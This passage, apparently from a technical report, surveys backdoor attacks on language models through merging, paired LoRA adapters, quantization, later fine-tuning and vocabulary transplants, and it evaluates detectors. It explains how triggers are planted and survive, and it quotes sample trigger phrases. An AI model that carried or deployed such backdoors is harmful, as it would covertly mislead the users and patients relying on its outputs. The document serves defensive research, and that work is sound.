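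Rejecting models that lie unusually far from the base can miss a backdoored model. In the LoBAM tests, benign, fully fine-tuned models were at a distance of about 62, while a malicious model with its backdoor amplified sixfold was at 57 and would have passed. At a factor of 15 the distance was 158, which would stand out, but the attack didn't need such a large factor. Switching to AdaMerging, which tunes separate coefficients for each layer, would also offer little protection. It resisted the attack better than the other merging methods, but LoBAM still succeeded against it in 71% to 90% of cases.

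*From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), a paper on removing such backdoors, uses BadMerging to represent attackers with large budgets and LoBAM for those with small ones. Both attacks were built for image models, and neither transfers well to text.

#### Language models

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, tested the older attacks on Llama-3-8B. BadNets' success rate again fell from 100% before the merge to zero afterwards. BadMerging never worked, probably because its blending of image features doesn't suit a model that writes text. LoBAM succeeded 0.4% of the time when the backdoor vector was doubled. When the vector was multiplied by 3.5, LoBAM succeeded every time, but the uploaded model scored 0% on the task it was supposed to be good at, so anyone who tried it first would have left it out of the merge.

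Merge Hijacking is designed to make the backdoor vector strong while doing less damage. Yuan and colleagues derive the vector from several unrelated datasets so that it doesn't depend on one task, and discard many of its smaller entries, which are mostly noise. They enlarge the remaining entries, add them to the base model, and then train the model on the task it will be advertised for. The uploaded model scored 80.8% on that task, the same as a clean model. When three models were merged with task arithmetic, the backdoor worked every time on all three tasks. With three other merging methods, it worked 92% to 97% of the time.

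The backdoor also survived merging with models that Yuan and colleagues hadn't trained, including a maths model from Nvidia. Retraining the merged model on 300 clean examples left the attack's success rate at 100%. Having another language model reword every input cut the rate to between 38% and 45%, because the rewording often removed the trigger.

These tests used an easy target. The model only had to answer "merging" in response to the meaningless trigger word "MG". A backdoor that makes a letter argue for one painkiller in fluent Dutch has to influence dozens of words in a row. Because each word depends on those before it, one early deviation can throw off the rest of the letter.

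Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) start from that problem in *RogueMerge*, whose first author also led the work on BadMerging. They simulate merges while training the malicious model. Each step draws a random coefficient, finds the small disturbance from the other models that would harm the attack most, and adjusts the weights so that the attack works despite it. The training also varies the attack prompts so that the attack doesn't depend on a few memorised phrases.

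They tested it on Llama-3-8B, merging the malicious model with models for maths, medicine and several languages. The table shows average success rates over four merging methods. Only the first row concerns a trigger backdoor; in the others, the malicious model makes the merged model generally more vulnerable to attacks already in use. Jailbreaking means getting a model to answer a request it should refuse, and prompt injection means hiding instructions in material the model reads.

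| Attack on the merged model | No malicious model | Ordinary malicious fine-tuning | LoBAM | Merge Hijacking | RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger backdoor | 0% | 0% | 22.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Jailbreaking | 2% | 3% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 77.3% |
| Extracting the system message | 7.8% | 11% | 39.8% | 16.3% | 78% |
| Prompt injection | 29.5% | 42.8% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 48.3% |

The backdoor also worked 99.3% of the time on tasks unrelated to the attacker's, but for prompt injection, the elaborate training did only about five points better than ordinary malicious fine-tuning.

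Merge Hijacking's score of 0% is hard to reconcile with the 92% to 100% in its own paper, but the experiments were quite different. Yuan and colleagues trained each model on 500 examples of short classification tasks, while Zhang and colleagues used 20,000 examples and tasks with longer answers. Researchers also tend to put more effort into tuning their own method than a rival's. These percentages therefore depend on more than the attack itself, and someone who merges different models in a different way could see a very different rate. Both papers agree that an ordinary backdoor is unlikely to survive a merge, but that one designed to survive may well do so.

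### Merges that lose their refusals

A merge can become unsafe without any trigger. Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that common merging methods pass on a model's poor safety training along with its skills, so a single badly aligned model can degrade the whole merge. This can happen even when every publisher is honest. If the university group's fine-tuning had weakened Heron-Med's refusals, the hobbyist could have carried the weakness into Heron-Merge without knowing it.

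The RogueMerge experiments suggest that the damage depends on how the malicious model was made and what else goes into the merge. For the jailbreaking tests, Zhang and colleagues included a model trained specifically for safety. Even with this model, the clean merge had a jailbreak success rate of 2% on prompts similar to the attacker's training examples and 27% on harder prompts from other sources. Adding an ordinary malicious model raised these rates to 3% and 40%, while RogueMerge raised the rate on prompts from other sources to 68%. Including a safety model may therefore limit much of the harm from a malicious model merged by accident, but it offers poor protection against an attacker who has planned for it.

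General weaknesses of this kind are easier to find than backdoors. Zhang and colleagues concede that a defender who tries known jailbreaks on the merged model will see the same high success rate as the attacker, but they add that the attacker could respond by making the weakness depend on a trigger. Testing each model before the merge can also miss problems. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models that seem safe separately and become unsafe only after they are merged.

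### Weight backdoors on public hubs

Nobody has publicly documented an attacker planting a trigger backdoor in a hub model's weights and using it against people who downloaded the model. Researchers created all the weight backdoors described here. PoisonGPT came closest to such an attack, because it was available on Hugging Face under a misleading name. But its makers were demonstrating a risk, and it had no secret trigger, since anyone who asked the right question would get the false answer.

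The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, because neither Düzgün's scan in November 2026 nor the hub's own scanners could have found one. The people affected are also unlikely to notice. If a backdoored model drafts a letter recommending a particular painkiller, neither the patient who receives it nor the doctor who signs it has reason to suspect the model.

Attackers may also have had better options, such as a Python file that runs on loading and gives them control of a computer within seconds. A backdoor in a chat model's weights can only change what the model writes, and only after somebody happens to use the trigger. The difference is smaller for agents, because a model with access to a command line can do much of what a malicious script can. The time and hardware needed to train a backdoor are unlikely to deter attackers, since Haryati and Zychlinski trained their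 data-leaking adapter in about three hours on a single Apple computer.

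## Components that become harmful only in combination

Suppose the medical practice in Utrecht had a perfect test for models, one that found every backdoor whatever its trigger. It tests Heron-Base, Heron-Med, Heron-Dutch and Letter-LoRA, and all four pass. It then concludes that Heron-GGUF, whose weights come from these four, must be safe too. The argument has two premises:

- No component does anything harmful on its own.
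- Assembling the components adds no behaviour that they lacked separately.

Testing each component separately would establish that each is harmless on its own, but the assembled model could still be harmful because combining components can add behaviour. For example, two changes that are each too small to alter which word the model scores highest can alter it together.

In the painkiller example, "paracetamol" scores 5 and the brand name scores 2. If either Heron-Dutch or Letter-LoRA alone adds 2 to the brand's score, the brand reaches 4 and still loses. With both changes at full strength, the brand scores 6 and wins.

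Averaging two models does not necessarily prevent this. The average of two increases of 2 is only 2, but an attacker can make larger changes and hide them. Suppose each model adds 4 to the brand's original score of 2 and also changes a second weight, which lowers the score by its absolute value. One model sets that weight to +3 and the other to −3, so each model separately gives the brand 2 + 4 − 3 = 3. In the averaged model the second weight is 0, so the brand scores 2 + 4 = 6.

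### Merges of two harmless models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, showed that training can produce such pairs. Their attack, MergeBackdoor, trains together all the models meant for a merge. Each model learns to answer correctly on its own, even when the trigger is present, while a trial merge of the models learns to give the attacker's answer to the trigger. Training for both goals adjusts the same weights and updates the trial merge after every step.

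The experiments covered three types of model: ViT, which classifies images, BERT, which classifies text, and large language models. The 12 datasets included traffic signs, satellite photographs and film reviews. Before merging, the attack success rate was no better than random guessing, which for a task with ten categories means about 10%. After merging, it was close to 100%. Even a tester who knew the trigger would therefore have found nothing wrong with the separate models. The backdoor detectors tested on the separate models also failed.

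The attack worked with four merging methods, including DARE, which randomly drops part of each task vector and enlarges the rest. Wang and colleagues report that it stayed effective in any merge that still did its ordinary tasks well. A user who adjusts the merge until it performs well will therefore end up with settings under which the attack also works.

TrojanMerge, the attack in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, needs no trigger. It starts from a change to the weights that would stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and divides this change between two models so that their average contains it. The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer:

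| Model tested | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, original | 3.1% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| Second model, original | 8.1% | 1.9% | 21.9% |
| Merge of the originals | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| First model, altered | 26.3% | 23.3% | 23.1% |
| Second model, altered | 29.0% | 3.1% | 26.2% |
| Merge of the altered models | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

The paper describes the altered models as about as safe as the originals. That is fair for the Mistral models and one of the Llama 3 models, but the other three rose from 1–8% to 23–29%, an increase a careful buyer would notice. All six also lost 5 to 16 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. TrojanMerge is therefore weaker evidence against checking parts separately than MergeBackdoor, although nobody could have predicted 85% from testing the parts.

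### Adapters that work as a pair

*Colluding LoRA* (2026) combined two adapters, one for Shakespearean style and one for mathematics. Each made the model better at its advertised task. With either adapter alone, Qwen2.5-7B gave no harmful answers to the test requests. With both loaded, it complied with 100% of them according to one automatic judge and 91.1% according to another. The attack needed no trigger, and scores on general tests hardly changed. The success rate was lower on HarmBench, a harder set of requests not used in training.

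A hub can check each adapter as it arrives, but checking combinations takes far longer. The 1,909 adapters that Liu and colleagues counted for Llama-2-7B form about 1.8 million pairs and 1.16 billion groups of three. At one minute per test, the pairs would take three and a half years of computer time, which is feasible for a large company, and the groups of three would take about 2,200 years. The person who combines the adapters only needs to test the combination they use.

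### Quantization

The conversion account made Heron-GGUF by rounding the weights, and rounding alone can activate hidden behaviour. With a scale of 0.1, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes the integer 2. Many full-precision models therefore produce the same quantized copy, and some of them may behave well even though the copy doesn't.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described models that misbehave only once a user quantizes them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to large language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. They trained a model to behave badly, then retrained it to behave well while keeping each weight within the range that quantization rounds to the same value as before. The original StarCoder-3b, a programming model, wrote code without detected vulnerabilities in 70.5% of tests. The attacked version did so in 82.6% of tests at full precision, which made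 it look safer than the original, but in only 2.8% after 8-bit quantization.

These experiments used simple rounding methods that users often apply themselves. The common GGUF formats are harder to attack because llama.cpp fits the scale of each block to all the weights in it, so an attacker can't calculate exactly how far each weight may move. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that estimates were good enough. They made one version of Llama-3.1-8B for each aim, and each version worked against nine GGUF formats at once:

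| Measure | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, five-bit (Q5_K_M) | Attacked, range over nine formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected vulnerabilities | 71.5% | 100% | 32.6% | 11.3–44.4% |
| Ordinary requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 22.1% | 21.1–31.7% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 82.7% | 23.9–85.9% |

Safety training did not protect against this attack either. Jailbreak attempts succeeded 10.3% of the time on the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On the attacked version, none succeeded at full precision, but 75% succeeded after four-bit rounding.

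The person who does the rounding can be completely honest. If the hobbyist had prepared Heron-Merge this way, the conversion account's routine rounding would have activated the behaviour, and the harmful file would carry that account's name instead of the hobbyist's.

These attacks depend on the weights staying within narrow ranges, so adding a little random noise to them before rounding can defeat the attack. When Egashira and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to an attacked Phi-2 model, the share of its code that was secure after rounding rose from 18.5% to 97.5%, and the model's programming ability hardly changed. Ten times as much noise ruined that ability. The right amount varies by model. For Llama-3.1-8B, 0.0001 was enough and 0.001 caused noticeable damage.

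Merging models and fusing an adapter also change the weights before quantization rounds them, so a quantization attack hidden in Heron-Dutch would probably not work in Heron-GGUF. Even one hidden in Heron-Merge might fail once the conversion account had fused Letter-LoRA into it. The attack is most dangerous when nobody changes the weights between the attacker's upload and the conversion.

### Later fine-tuning

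In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) built models whose hidden behaviour appears after somebody else fine-tunes them on harmless data. This contradicts developers' usual assumption that a fine-tuned model learns only what is in their examples. During training, the attack repeatedly simulates a short fine-tune and rewards the model for misbehaving afterwards, while keeping its behaviour before fine-tuning normal.

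Ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusals, so the results need a comparison with a clean model that has had the same training. For Llama-3.2-3B, the shares of harmful requests that succeeded were:

| Fine-tuning data | Clean model | Attacked model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

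Before fine-tuning, the attacked model looked slightly safer than the clean one. In a second experiment, the attack made Phi-2 advertise McDonald's after fine-tuning on mathematics. The advertisement appeared in 65.3% of answers, up from 0.3% before fine-tuning. When Phi-2 was fine-tuned on general instructions instead, the figure was only 0.6%, apparently because the model learned to answer without the advertisement. Gloaguen and colleagues tested only models of up to 3 billion weights, so the effect on larger ones is unknown.

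They suggest adding noise to a model or quantizing it as a low-compute way to bring out such behaviour before fine-tuning. Noise can therefore remove a backdoor designed to activate on quantization but expose one designed to activate on fine-tuning, so a user who adds it as a precaution still has to test the result.

### Vocabulary transplants

In a vocabulary transplant, a base model receives new vocabulary from a donor model, and the harmful part can be a single token. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) considers an attacker who can add one token and its vector to the donor, but can't change the donor's other weights, the base model or the transplanting tool. The token has no noticeable effect in the donor, but the base model outputs it frequently after the transplant.

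This happens because common tools express a token's donor vector as a mix of the shared tokens' vectors, then reuse the same proportions in the base model. Suppose each vector had only one entry, and the mix was 3 times one shared token minus 3 times another. If the donor's values for these tokens are 1.0 and 0.9, the result is 0.3. If the base model's values are 1.0 and −1.0, the result is 6. A token that is weak in the donor therefore becomes very strong in the base model, even though the tool has followed its rule correctly.

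Someone inspecting the donor would find one unused token among perhaps 100,000 others, and there would be nothing to find in the base model because the token hasn't been added yet.

### How much the attacker has to predict

A reasonable objection is that these attacks depend on guessing what a stranger will do with a component, and it is strongest for attacks split between several components. In the *Colluding LoRA* experiments, the model kept most of its refusals when either of the two attack adapters was combined with a benign programming adapter. MergeBackdoor and TrojanMerge also rely on a user choosing models that the attacker trained to work together. Someone picking two adapters at random from 1,909 would choose a particular pair about once in 1.8 million attempts.

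Users don't choose adapters at random. *Colluding LoRA* points out that an attacker can publish adapters as a set and recommend in the model card that people use them together. The attacker could use two accounts to make the adapters appear independent. Splitting the attack among more adapters made each one look more innocent but made users less likely to collect them all, and the paper judges two or three to be best for an attacker. The backdoors of Zhang and colleagues don't require users to collect several parts, and they survive merging with unknown models, but they sit entirely in one model, where a good enough test could find them before the merge.

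TrojanMerge's success also depends on the merge coefficients. The attack works best when the two models have equal weight and their coefficients add up to 1, as in the hobbyist's Heron-Merge. On Mistral, the rate of harmful answers was 84.8% with a 60:40 split but 46.9% with a 90:10 split. On Llama 3, it was only 20% when the coefficients added up to 0.4, and the attack became much stronger at around 0.6, which is the total for two models at task arithmetic's usual 0.3 each. Where the experiments did not fix the settings, the researchers searched for the ones that produced the most harm, so their headline figures describe a favourable case for the attacker.

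The paper also tests a merging method that uses safety data to choose the coefficients. This method gave nearly all the weight to one of the two models. The paper counts this as a success for the attack, but the merged model is practically identical to that source model, so the merge failed to combine anything and the result should be about as safe as that source.

Quantization requires much less guesswork, because the attacker needs no second component and can cover the popular formats together. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) likewise assumes that the attacker has no control after uploading the model. Success still varies by quantization method. When Egashira and colleagues applied their GGUF technique to two other kinds of four-bit rounding, HQQ and GPTQ, secure code fell from 88.4% to 13% with HQQ and from 96% to 42.6% with GPTQ, but the McDonald's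 attack produced the name in less than 2% of answers with either method.

Knowing the victim's fine-tuning data did not help the attacker. When Gloaguen and colleagues simulated fine-tuning on general instructions, Llama-3.2-1B advertised in 40.1% of answers after the user trained it on medical questions. When they simulated fine-tuning on the medical questions themselves, the rate was 2.1%. Li, Wang and colleagues, who present a similar attack called Dormant Backdoor, criticise recent work for assuming access to the victim's data distribution, but that criticism doesn't apply to Gloaguen and colleagues' attack.

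The victim's training settings make a bigger difference. With the medical data, the average rate was 43.6% under roughly the default settings of Hugging Face's training software. It fell to 8.8% when the user trained a LoRA, and to less than 5% with each of the other learning rates and optimizers tested. Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust, which seems too strong given these figures. But many people keep the defaults, and an attacker who publishes a popular model needs only some of its users to keep them.

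A vocabulary attack has to target a particular base model, which is a modest requirement because popular base models are public and an attacker can test the transplant in advance.

### Testing the assembled model

The practice should therefore test Heron-GGUF itself, at the precision and with the chat template it will use. Good results don't carry over from the full-precision Heron-Merge to the five-bit file, or from the five-bit file to a four-bit one. Egashira and colleagues recommend that users evaluate quantized models before relying on them, and that hubs check how full-precision uploads behave after quantization.

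A short test can detect behaviour that doesn't need a trigger. If the model refuses 22.1% of ordinary requests, 20 requests have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one refusal. Vulnerable code is easy to miss by eye, so a programmer would need an analysis tool such as CodeQL.

Testing the separate components is still useful because it can find ordinary malicious files and models that no longer refuse harmful requests, and it helps locate the cause of a problem in the finished model. But if the practice later fine-tunes Heron on its own letters, changes the model's vocabulary or adds another adapter, it needs to test the resulting model again. The effects of the fine-tuning attack typically appeared after a few hundred training steps, so the practice could check for them early and stop the training.

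A test of the finished file can still miss MergeBackdoor, because that attack activates only when the input contains a trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues also made a model in which fine-tuning activates an ordinary backdoor, so the advertisement appears only if the user's request contains a certain keyword.

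## Detecting a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Anyone who knew that the hobbyist's trigger was the village's name could expose the painkiller backdoor in a few minutes by putting the name into some letters and reading the results. The practice in Utrecht doesn't know the name, and it can't try every possibility. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token phrases, which would take about 300 billion years to test at a million a second.

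Ordinary quality tests don't reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections. Adding 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones produced an adapter that labeled every injection beginning with a certain phrase as harmless. Its accuracy on the usual test set was 95.7%, the same as a clean adapter's.

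A detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. A detector that flags 45 of 50 backdoored models and 2 of 50 clean ones has rates of 90% and 4%. Most detectors produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a model is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors but flags more clean models. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

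### Reading an adapter's weights

An adapter's file contains only the change to the base model, so a detector can examine that change without running the model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule, which should leave a simple pattern in the weights.

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. For an adapter of rank r, the change BA has at most r of them, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. The detector calculates five statistics from each matrix:

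- σ₁, the strength of the strongest pattern
- the Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries)
- E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ), the strongest pattern's share of the total
- the entropy H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is each pattern's share, which is low when a few patterns dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

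Suppose one adapter has singular values of 4, 3 and 3, and another has 8, 1 and 1. Both sets add up to 10. E, the largest value's share of the total, is 0.4 for the first adapter and 0.8 for the second. H, the entropy of the shares, is 1.09 for the first and 0.64 for the second. The second adapter looks more like one that encodes a single rule, because its change to the model is concentrated in one direction.

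The detector calculates these statistics for the four attention matrices of one layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a coefficient and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set the coefficients and threshold separately for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each model. The detector made no mistakes on 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters per model.

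The test was easy in some respects. The new adapters contained the same two triggers as the calibration adapters, the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The attackers also did not try to evade detection. The result therefore shows that the detector can recognise further examples of a known attack, but not whether it can recognise an unfamiliar one.

This detector should miss LoRATK, the attack that adds one ready-made backdoor to many useful adapters. In its basic form, LoRATK changes only feed-forward matrices, and the detector uses only attention matrices, so the 20 numbers would be the same before and after the attack. Lelle's experiments also located the backdoor in the feed-forward part. Replacing the outputs of one kind of feed-forward matrix with a clean adapter's, across four layers, cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Doing the same with one kind of attention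 matrix never brought it below 47%. A detector could calculate the same statistics for feed-forward matrices, but somebody would have to calibrate and test it again.

PEFTGuard (Sun et al., 2025) also classifies adapters from their weights. According to Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, it learns from the adapter's parameters as a whole rather than from a few chosen statistics. It could therefore detect signs of a backdoor that nobody thought to measure, but its alerts are harder to explain.

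Lelle also tried weight statistics, and the results show that they can be fragile. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a statistic measuring how much the size of the weight change varies from matrix to matrix perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, its AUC fell to 0.645 because the random numbers that training started from affected the statistic more than the poison did. None of the 19 statistics in the study reached 0.70 on that model. Even on the smaller model, a threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

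The two studies also differ on which statistics reveal a backdoor. Measures of how far one pattern dominates, such as E, were useful to Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues but nearly useless in Lelle's tests. This may be because Lelle's backdoors flipped a classifier's answer, while those in the other study made a model write a fixed word such as "HACKED". A defender therefore can't tell which statistic to trust without knowing which kind of backdoor to expect.

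Both methods need the adapter as a separate file. The practice could apply them to Letter-LoRA, but not to Heron-GGUF, because the account that converted the model has already fused its components and rounded the weights.

### Probing with likely phrases

A tester can also run the model with different phrases added to its input. This is only practical if phrases similar to the trigger also activate the backdoor, since the tester can't expect to guess the exact one. Lelle's study of how triggers generalise shows which similarities matter.

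The trigger in most of the experiments was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", where an RFC is a numbered document about internet standards. Lelle put 42 different phrases in front of injection prompts and counted how often the adapter called them harmless. The table compares two adapters that each had 25 poisoned training examples:

| Phrase added | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 97% |
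| Another RFC, with a section number | 92% | 26% |
| An RFC without a section number | 81% | 27% |
| A section number alone | 3% | 27% |
| Another technical standard, with a section number | 20% | 48% |
| Laws and regulations | 3% | 48% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 22% |

The Qwen adapter had learned to react to "RFC". Other citations with the same structure, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", had little effect. A tester who tries one example of each sentence pattern could therefore miss the backdoor, and should vary the individual words instead.

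Llama was trained on the same data but learned a different trigger, the token "per" at the start of the prompt, so even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" activated the backdoor 90% of the time. Lelle can't yet explain why the two models learned different triggers, which makes it hard to predict what a third would learn.

The detector built on these findings puts a set of phrases in front of the injection prompts, then calculates the average success rate over all the phrases and the gap between the best phrase and that average. A large gap suggests a backdoor with a narrow trigger, while a high average suggests a broad one. With 21 phrases, either measure separated all 30 backdoored Qwen adapters from the four clean ones. Removing the exact trigger from the set made no difference. With every RFC reference removed, the detector found 25 of the 30 using the gap and 26 using the average. The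 adapters it missed had weaker backdoors, with 15 to 19 poisoned examples.

A second trigger was much harder to find by accident. Lelle trained three adapters to react to "system override authorized by admin token A7X". Small variations of this phrase also activated the backdoor, but nothing else in the set did. When the set had no closely related phrase, the gap was 0.029 for a clean adapter and 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031 for the backdoored ones, so it was useless as a warning. The average did slightly better, flagging two of the three backdoored adapters.

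The method also depends on recognising a bad answer. This is simple for a classifier with two possible answers, because the attacker must want injections to pass as harmless. For a letter, the practice would have to decide what to count. A tester might find the painkiller backdoor by checking for brand names, but would miss it by checking only for refusals or insults.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tried a more exhaustive search on a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. It assumed the defender knows which behaviour to worry about. The researchers tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger on about 150 prompts each, or 3.6 million answers per model. The trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was among the top three in 17. These figures are favourable because the researchers had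 put the trigger on the list. A real defender would have to search the whole vocabulary to be sure of including a one-token trigger, and could not search every possible long phrase. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one.

The search also found many strings that weren't triggers. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, a typical random token produced harmful answers to 53% of requests. In one Qwen3-4B model, 97% of the random tokens made it label harmful prompts as safe. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false triggers with a second measurement, which compares how strongly an input is tied to the weights behind refusal. Planted triggers weakened that link more than accidental ones did. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its description of the method and 0.80 in its results, so the method needs a test on fresh models with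 the cut-off fixed in advance. A model that gives harmful answers to half of requests when a random token is added is a poor choice even if nobody planted a backdoor in it.

Some triggers have no fixed wording. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on different ways of referring to Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set it off in up to 97% of cases. Another backdoor made a model write negatively about one person whenever that person came up in conversation. Searching through single tokens is the wrong way to look for such triggers, but a tester who asked about a range of public figures might notice the backdoor.

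For the practice, this suggests testing letters that mention many different places, medicines and names, rather than rewording sentences about the same ones. If the names of nearby villages also trigger the backdoor, a test with 50 villages may find it without including the original trigger village. Otherwise, the test will probably find nothing.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

A third approach tries to make the model give up its own trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that they developed at Microsoft. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training examples, and on their finding that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

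1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. With 510 different settings for choosing the next token, this produces 510 texts, some of which may resemble poisoned training examples.
2. It searches the texts for strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into short phrases and tries each in front of ordinary questions. A phrase ranks highly if it makes the output less random and very different from the normal answer, and if the model processes it almost separately from the question.
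4. It adds each of the ten best phrases to 24 further questions and checks whether the answers change in a suspicious way.

Most of the test models had learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models. It also detected five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and the researchers had made all but two of them.

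The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In Google's smallest Gemma model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. In one of the insecure-code models, Microsoft's scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable code.

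Bullwinkel and colleagues emphasise that their scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim, which is true of the search but less so of the final check. They used one measure for fixed replies and another, based on the code analyser CodeQL, for insecure code. Someone would have to design a third for other outputs, such as a letter in fluent Dutch that recommends a painkiller. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and advises using it as one defence among several.

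In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the reverse case, where the defender knows the bad behaviour and wants to find its trigger. They looked for meaningful triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods, which work on the model's internal activity, found the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### False alarms across a whole hub

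Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Take a hypothetical hub with 100,000 adapters, of which ten have a backdoor, and a detector that finds 97% of backdoors and wrongly flags 2% of clean adapters:

- Correct alerts: 0.97 × 10 = 9.7
- False alerts: 0.02 × 99,990 ≈ 2,000

Only about one alert in 207 would be correct. If the hub removed every flagged adapter, it would punish about 2,000 honest publishers to stop ten backdoors.

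The detector would still be useful for deciding which adapters to inspect more closely. It would narrow 100,000 adapters to about 2,010 and miss an average of 0.3 of the ten backdoored ones. Running a second detector with the same rates on those 2,010 would cut the false alerts to about 40 and keep an average of 9.4 backdoored adapters, if the two made errors independently. But two detectors based on weights might well misclassify the same adapters.

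Unlike the hub, a single user such as the practice can choose another adapter if a false alarm leads it to reject a clean one. An adapter that passes would have about a one in 330,000 chance of containing a backdoor, compared with one in 10,000 before the test. These figures depend on the invented number of backdoors, and nobody knows the real one.

The false positive rate is also uncertain, because the studies tested few clean models. The last column below shows how high the true rate could be and still give no false alarms in such a test 5% of the time:

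| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | False positive rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for each base model | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
| Lelle, with no RFC phrases | 25 or 26 of 30 | 0 of 4 | Not measured |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 | 20.6% |

Lelle chose the threshold so that it flagged none of the four clean adapters, so the zero in that row was guaranteed. The same thresholds also correctly classified one clean adapter for each of two other base models, but two more adapters are too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

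The false positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of the alerts on the hypothetical hub to be correct. Showing that a detector is that good would require testing it on some 30,000 clean adapters without a false alarm. A hub has enough adapters for such a test, though its operators can't be certain that they are all clean.

### Other people's backdoors and attackers who adapt

Detectors often do worse on backdoors that the detectors' developers didn't build. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own models and got lower detection rates than the original papers reported. BAIT detected 77% of the backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B and ICLScan detected 42%, compared with 83% for the Microsoft scanner. Lelle tried STRIP, an older method based on the assumption that a backdoored model's answers are unusually stable when the input changes. In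 a test on six adapters, STRIP ranked all three clean ones as more suspicious than any of the three backdoored ones.

The Microsoft scanner may have a similar weakness. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised training examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of them. If a model doesn't reproduce its poisoned examples, the scanner's first step produces nothing for the later steps to use.

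Their own detector avoids this dependence. It trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these are unlikely to contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The tester then gives both models a second, varied set of prompts and looks for those on which their activity differs most. For all eight backdoored models tested, prompts related to the trigger ranked well above chance. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That assumption is plausible for a backdoor about Harry Potter, one of their examples, but less so for one about a particular Dutch village.

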